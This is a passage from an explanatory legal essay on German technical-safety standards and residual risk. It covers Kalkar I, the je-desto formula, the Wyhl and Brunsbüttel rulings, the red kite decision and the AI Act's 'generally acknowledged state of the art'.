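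Written rules make the state of the art even harder to distinguish from the generally recognised rules. *Analytische Betrachtung des unbestimmten Rechtsbegriffs ‚Stand der Technik‘* (Knust 2021), an engineering dissertation on workplace, fire and environmental protection, gives the example of a foundry in Siegen. Until mid-2016 the foundry secured its casting pits with removable posts and chains. It then introduced newly designed posts based on an official technical rule for workplaces, which set down the state of the art for protection against falls. Such a rule makes the state of the art easier to apply, because a safety inspector can read it instead of joining a debate among engineers. But the inspector then does much the same as an official who looks up a generally recognised rule.

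Benda observed that expert committees largely determine the state of the art in practice and may even freeze it. He mentioned the government's technical instructions on air quality, which the Federal Administrative Court had treated as an "anticipated expert opinion". This means that experts have given their opinion in advance for all similar cases, so a court need not start again in each one. Benda would not approve this practice in general and thought that judges still had to check such rules.

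The official committees can go beyond recording what the industry already does. The committee for operational safety, which advises the labour ministry on work equipment, can also develop rules that are not yet common in practice. This keeps the state of the art ahead of ordinary practice. *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* reports criticism that the procedure is less open than that of the private bodies and gives the public almost no opportunity to object to a draft.

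### DIN standards as evidence

A DIN standard is only evidence of what an open formula requires, and the strength of that evidence depends on the formula. It is strongest for the generally recognised rules of technology, because practitioners help to write the standard and outsiders can object to the draft. An official who finds that a machine meets the relevant standard will usually have no reason to look further.

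In 1998 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held in a dispute over sound insulation in housing that DIN standards may reflect the recognised rules of technology or fall behind them. A builder who had met every figure in the standard could therefore still have delivered defective work if practitioners had since come to expect better insulation.

A standard is weaker evidence of the state of the art because it stays the same until a committee revises it, as the *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office (BAFU), points out. The statutory formula has no such delay, but nobody can simply look up the current state of technical development. In the invented example, a standard might still describe only the ordinary valve years after the electronic system had been shown to work.

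A published technical standard carries the least weight under the state of science and technology, because later research may have revealed a danger that the committee that wrote it did not know about. The lack of a published standard for a device that acts within a hundredth of a second does not make the device unnecessary. The objection that the three formulas merge therefore has much less force here. Two officials might reach the same result under the generally recognised rules and the state of the art, but only the state of science and technology can oblige them to refuse a nuclear plant even if it has the best equipment available.

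### The formulas in current law

All three formulas remain in use. The generally recognised rules of technology still govern gas and electricity installations, and the Genetic Engineering Act applies the state of science and technology to precautions in laboratories that work with genetically modified organisms. German IT-security law relies on the state of the art. Under section 30 of the BSI Act (BSI is the federal office for information security), in force in its present form since December 2025, companies in important sectors must protect their systems with measures that "should" comply with the state of the art. In German statutes, "should" usually means that a company must comply unless its case is exceptional. The section also lets companies take account of their size and the cost of the measures. The state of the art suits this field because attackers find new methods quickly, and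 a company that waited until a defence was generally accepted would often be too late.

European product law usually works differently, with EU legislation setting essential requirements and European standards bodies filling in the technical details. A manufacturer who follows their standards is presumed to comply with the requirements. According to *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben*, the EU did not simply adopt the German method because no generally recognised rules of technology applied equally in all member states.

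The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines the two approaches. It provides for European standards, but Article 8(1) also requires high-risk AI systems to meet the Act's requirements "taking into account" their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The German version has *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*. To a lawyer trained on Kalkar, this phrase is a contradiction, because it combines the general acceptance required by the lowest standard with the name of the next one, *Stand der Technik*, which is meant to remove that requirement.

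The same expression appears in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, so the drafters were probably not trying to place AI between two German standards. Because the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU terms independently of national law, German case law cannot settle whether a provider must adopt a better safety method that only one developer has used successfully. The words "generally acknowledged" suggest that it need not, at least until other specialists have accepted the method.

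Under the Act as adopted, these requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already fell under EU safety rules, such as lifts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the European standards were not ready.

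## Residual risk and who decides when experts disagree

Nobody can prove that a reactor will never have a serious accident, so the Federal Constitutional Court had to explain how much safety the law can demand. It did so in the last part of the decision, where it tested section 7 against the fundamental rights of people who might be harmed.

### The duty to protect

Fundamental rights traditionally protect people against the state. At Kalkar the danger came from a company, and the state had only issued the permit. The judges therefore relied on the *duty to protect* (Schutzpflicht), which obliges the state to guard life and health against harm from others. Benda, in a 1981 lecture printed in the volume by Benda and colleagues, traced this duty to the court's first abortion ruling in 1975. The court invoked it again in 1977, when terrorists were holding the employers' leader Hanns Martin Schleyer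 hostage. It applied the duty to technology in Kalkar I, and added in the Mülheim-Kärlich decision of 1979 that the state shares responsibility for the dangers of a nuclear plant.

What the duty requires depends on the kind of danger, how close and how large it is, which right it threatens, and what rules already exist. The judges thought the possible consequences of nuclear power were so serious that even a small probability of harm obliged parliament to act.

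The court also distinguished residual damage from residual risk. If a plant were certain to injure even a few of its neighbours, section 7 would rule out the licence. To permit such injuries, parliament would have had to name the fundamental right it was restricting, as Article 19 of the Basic Law requires. But section 7 does allow a licence when future harm is merely possible. The court held that such a possibility can violate fundamental rights before any harm occurs, because a statute can be unconstitutional even if serious dangers to those rights arise only when officials carry it out.

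### Why the constitution does not demand certainty

The judges began their argument against absolute safety with how engineers estimate risk. Engineers infer how often equipment will fail from how often similar equipment has failed. For a new kind of plant they lack such a record, so they rely on simulated events. In both cases the estimate rests on experience, and new experience can overturn it. The judges thought this was true even of the laws of nature, and described human knowledge as only ever at "the latest state of unrefuted possible error".

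A statute that required certainty would therefore be impossible to satisfy. It would also rule out nearly all technology, since dams, lifts and chemical works involve the same uncertainty.

The court adopted a test from Breuer instead of requiring certainty. The authority may grant a licence only if, given the state of science and technology, harm to life, health and property is "practically excluded". The uncertainty that remains beyond the threshold of "practical reason" comes from the limits of human knowledge. Nobody can remove it, and all citizens have to bear it as a burden of living in society.

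Benda, who had not sat on the case, concluded that there is no fundamental right to a life free of risk, but that citizens have a claim to have risk minimised, which corresponds to the state's duty to protect them. His example was the duty to keep radiation exposure as low as possible even below the dose limits. On this reading, a neighbour cannot stop a plant by showing that an accident is conceivable, but can object that the authority accepted a risk that a further precaution would have reduced.

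The court's argument refutes the demand for certainty, but it applies to technology in general, so it cannot show that the remaining risk of a particular technology is acceptable. A country can accept the risk of dams and still reject breeder reactors, and the court left that choice to parliament.

People also do not bear the burden equally. Maas lived a kilometre from the reactor, while most people who would have used its electricity lived much further away. Nuclear waste extends the burden to future generations. Benda cited the legal scholar Hasso Hofmann, who argued that the state must not expose distant generations to more danger than it may impose on people alive today. Benda agreed that residual risk might need to be judged differently over such long periods.

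Others have objected that "practical reason" is an empty phrase. Benda partly agreed. He called it almost self-evident in safety law but said it could not mark a firm boundary, because applying it involves a value judgement. An official cannot tell from the phrase whether a one-in-a-million chance is low enough. It does establish, however, that an opponent needs more than an accident scenario that nobody can disprove.

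### Danger, precaution and residual risk

Lawyers took three categories from the decision. *Averting danger*, a concept from police law, applies when events, left to themselves, are sufficiently likely to cause harm. Officials usually judge this from ordinary experience. *Precaution against risk* concerns less likely harm, which experts cannot rule out and can estimate only by extrapolating from what they know. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains when the authority has no further duty to require precautions.

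For example, a growing crack in a reactor's cooling pipe is a danger because inspectors know that such pipes burst. If the pipe is sound but a rare earthquake could break both it and its backup, the operator may have to take precautions against that risk. A chain of failures that experts can describe but consider practically impossible belongs to the residual risk.

The categories matter because they can determine whether cost limits an operator's duties. Breuer and the law professor Peter Marburger argued that operators must avert dangers whatever the cost, but need take precautions against lesser risks only if the precautions are technically feasible and reasonably priced. Benda thought the constitution allowed this, provided that cost did not influence the finding that scientists consider a precaution necessary, and feasibility did not determine where residual risk begins. Without these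 conditions, an operator could call a danger a risk and so escape the rule that an authority must refuse a licence when a necessary precaution cannot yet be built.

The boundaries were never clear. The Kalkar judges deliberately avoided defining the terms, and Marburger (1981) complained of a deplorable variety of them in nuclear law, where some writers distinguished "residual risk" (Restrisiko) from "remainder of risk" (Risikorest). Ossenbühl, who had written the operating company's legal opinion in the Kalkar case, wanted to drop the category of risk and use only danger, because nobody could say where one stopped and the other began. His proposal has the advantage of staying close to the statute, which refers only to "precaution against damage". But officials would still have to decide how improbable an accident must be before they can ignore it.

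### Graver harm, lower probability

The Federal Constitutional Court's main guidance on that point was that the acceptable probability of an accident "must be lower as the type and consequences of harm become more serious" (in the English excerpts of the judgment). German lawyers call this the *je-desto* formula ("the more, the less").

Police law already allowed officers to act on a small probability of harm when the possible harm was great. For example, they clear a railway station after an anonymous bomb threat, although most such threats are hoaxes. In the volume by Benda and colleagues, Ossenbühl observed that such cases are exceptional in police work but normal in nuclear law, where the probability of damage is close to zero but the damage could be catastrophic.

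A simple calculation shows how the two quantities balance. Engineers commonly define risk as the extent of the harm multiplied by its probability:

- An accident that would kill 10 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year causes an expected 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 deaths a year.
- An accident that would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance causes an expected 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 deaths a year.

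An accident that would kill 10,000 people has to be a thousand times less likely than one that would kill 10 for the expected harm to be the same. Someone who thinks losing 10,000 people in one day is worse than losing 10 people on each of a thousand occasions would demand an even lower probability.

The judges did not adopt this calculation and set no number. They required the probability to be as low as possible.

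Dieter Smidt, who ran the institute for reactor development at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, described the resulting embarrassment in another of the 1981 lectures. Engineers could now roughly estimate the risk of a whole plant, which raised the question of what figure parliament would accept. Smidt quoted an old Bavarian lawyer's answer that parliament would then have to sentence a certain number of people to death with a probability of 1 in 100,000. He understood the difficulty but thought that avoiding the question meant refusing to face the problem. Marburger replied in effect that the science behind such figures was still too weak to write them into law.

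The sliding rule could also be taken too far, because even an absurdly small probability might seem to justify a ban if the imagined harm is large enough. The Constitutional Court faced such a case when someone complained that particle-collision experiments at CERN, the European nuclear research organisation near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. The court rejected the complaint as insufficiently substantiated in its order *2 BvR 2502/08* (2010). However great the feared damage, the complainant had to show at least a conceivable connection between the experiments and the catastrophe, and a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough.

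### The two Wyhl rulings

German courts in the 1970s disagreed about how much of the assessment of residual risk they should do themselves. In March 1977, more than a year before Kalkar I, the administrative court in Freiburg annulled the first partial permit for a nuclear power station at Wyhl on the upper Rhine because the plans did not include burst protection, a massive shell around the steel vessel that holds the reactor core. The judges thought a burst vessel would be so catastrophic that the plant needed the shell, even though a burst was extremely unlikely. Commentators read this as a demand for almost absolute safety.

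Smidt considered it a bad judgment from an engineer's point of view. Nobody had ever built such a shell. Planners had only considered one for a prototype near a city, and the court had applied the idea to a large plant without knowing how it would work there. Smidt also gave examples of precautions that had backfired. In 1974, reviewers had set such strict requirements for the reactor's outer safety container that manufacturers switched to high-strength steels. These proved less tough and easier to spoil in welding, and the industry later stopped using them. Brackets meant to restrain broken pipes could obstruct inspections and expose workers to more radiation. Smidt worked for the nuclear industry's main research partner, but his examples show that a court looking at one component can make the whole plant less safe.

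Kalkar I expressly left open how closely courts should check such decisions. The judges mentioned the possibility that a court need only ask whether the authority had stayed within the "bandwidth" of scientific opinion. The question was difficult because Article 19(4) of the Basic Law guarantees everyone effective protection by the courts against the state.

Marburger favoured looser judicial review. He argued that the licensing authority had already consulted experts and heard the public, so a judge who commissioned a new opinion would often just replace one debatable expert view with another. Papier (1981) considered the system dysfunctional, partly because up to three levels of court came on top of a formal licensing procedure. Benda, who was more cautious, thought judges could concentrate on procedure and leave the substance to the authority, but only after parliament had laid down who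 sat on the expert committees and how they worked. Until then, he thought, the committees' rules should not bind the courts.

The law professor Fritz Nicklisch proposed taking the decision away from both officials and judges. He argued that all three statutory standards referred to the majority view of the experts, which officials should find out by social research. Marburger objected that majorities are easy to manufacture, and that the rule would delay the use of new safety findings until most experts had accepted them, which defeats the purpose of the two stricter standards. Another objection was constitutional, since how much risk people must accept is a value judgement, and voters cannot hold a majority of engineers responsible for it.

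A higher court in Mannheim reversed the Freiburg judgment in 1982, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the permit on 19 December 1985. According to a 2008 court letter quoted in IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a brief from a lawsuit over the Biblis nuclear plant, the Federal Administrative Court held that the law makes the executive responsible for weighing scientific disputes and estimating the resulting risk, and that judges may not substitute their own assessment. The court cited Kalkar I in support, although the Constitutional Court had left this point undecided.

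The ruling on the Wyhl power station, which was never built, gave the executive more freedom in judging the evidence. It also required the executive to consider all tenable scientific views, not just the prevailing one, and to take account of possible harm even where scientists could neither confirm nor rule out the cause. *Licensing procedure by steps, indemnity precaution, control by administrative courts* (1986), a commentary on the ruling, predicted that it would matter in other fields of law as well.

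### Aircraft as a residual risk

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities had to decide whether a deliberate airliner crash belonged to the residual risk. In *BVerwG 7 C 39.07* (2008), a dispute over a spent-fuel store at Brunsbüttel, the Federal Administrative Court set aside a ruling of the Schleswig-Holstein court and sent the case back. The Schleswig-Holstein court then revoked the storage licence in 2013 because the authority had not properly investigated and assessed the danger from such attacks. So although judges may not make their own estimate of the risk, they can still revoke a licence if they find that the authority's estimate lacks a sufficient basis.

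In 2012 the Federal Administrative Court held that operators had to take precautions against a deliberate crash and that authorities could not dismiss it as a residual risk. The court's *Judgment of 21 January 2021* (2021) reached a different result for Isar 1, a Bavarian reactor that was being dismantled. An environmental association complained that the licence ignored a crash onto new storage areas for low- and medium-level radioactive material. The court accepted the authority's view that a crash there could do little damage and that the areas were unlikely to attract terrorists, so such a crash was "virtually excluded".

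The same kind of attack can therefore require precautions at one site and count as residual risk at another. The sliding rule benefits the operator here, because more uncertainty is tolerable when the potential harm is smaller. The judges also confirmed that the authority decides case by case where to draw the line. They called this power a "functional reservation" (Funktionsvorbehalt), which the courts can review only to a limited extent.

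Until August 2021, this power rested on the courts' interpretation of the Atomic Energy Act. An amendment that month wrote it into the Act, but only for protection against sabotage and other attacks. Parliament confirmed the executive's role in this area but did not say how much risk the executive may accept.

### Red kites and the duty to set standards

The Constitutional Court returned to the limits of scientific knowledge in a case about wind turbines and red kites, a protected bird of prey. The authorities had refused to let two companies build turbines because they would significantly increase the risk of killing the birds. Experts had no generally recognised method for counting the kites or estimating how many would hit the blades. The administrative courts therefore gave the authorities a "prerogative of assessment" and reviewed their conclusions only to a limited extent. The companies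 complained that this denied them effective legal protection.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 23 October 2018* (2018) dismissed the complaints as inadmissible, mainly because the companies had not argued in the lower courts that a recognised method existed. But it explained in detail what a court must do when the science runs out:

1. The court has to establish whether experts really lack a recognised method. If one has prevailed, the authority must use it.
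2. If there is none, the court examines whether the authority's method is tenable and whether the objections to it undermine its assumptions or conclusions.
3. If the method survives, the court may rely on the authority's assessment as long as it is plausible, even if the other side's method is tenable too.
4. The court still checks the procedure, the facts and whether irrelevant considerations influenced the result.

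In the Wyhl ruling, the court limited its review because the law had assigned the assessment to the executive. The judges in the red kite case gave a different reason, that nobody could know which assessment was right and a court's guess was no more likely to be correct than an official's. Schröder points out in *Auswirkungen ökologischer Erkenntnisdefizite auf die verwaltungsgerichtliche Kontrolle* that the court rejected a special administrative power and accepted only a factual limit on review. Unlike a power to make the final assessment, such a limit needs no basis in statute, and it disappears once researchers agree on a method.

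The judges then addressed parliament's duties, citing Kalkar I for the essentialness doctrine. Where a gap in knowledge affects fundamental rights, parliament may wait for a while in the hope that researchers will close it. In the longer term it must ensure that officials and courts have further standards, at least in an ordinance. It could, for example, set up expert bodies to agree on uniform methods, or lay down how an authority should choose between several tenable opinions. Without such standards, parliament would evade its responsibility, private experts would gain uncontrolled influence over state decisions, and authorities would apply the same law differently.

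These remarks did not affect the outcome, but the court put them in a headnote. They go further than Kalkar I, which allowed parliament to leave the details open without a time limit. They also come close to Wolf's 1984 demand that parliament at least regulate the committees. The two decisions are still compatible, because an ordinance can keep pace with research. In 2022 parliament wrote distances for the red kite into the Federal Nature Conservation Act. A turbine less than 500 metres from a nest now counts as a significantly increased risk, and the Act sets out how to examine sites further away.

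The court's climate decision of 24 March 2021 also relies on Kalkar I for the rule that the duty to protect applies before anyone has been harmed. But the court refused to extend the argument for open statutes to the Climate Change Act, which had left the government to set the yearly emission limits after 2030 by ordinance. The judges held that parliament had to settle the essentials itself. They reasoned that dynamic protection of fundamental rights did not justify leaving these open, because the law's task here was to give people enough notice to develop alternatives to fossil fuels, not to keep pace with new knowledge.
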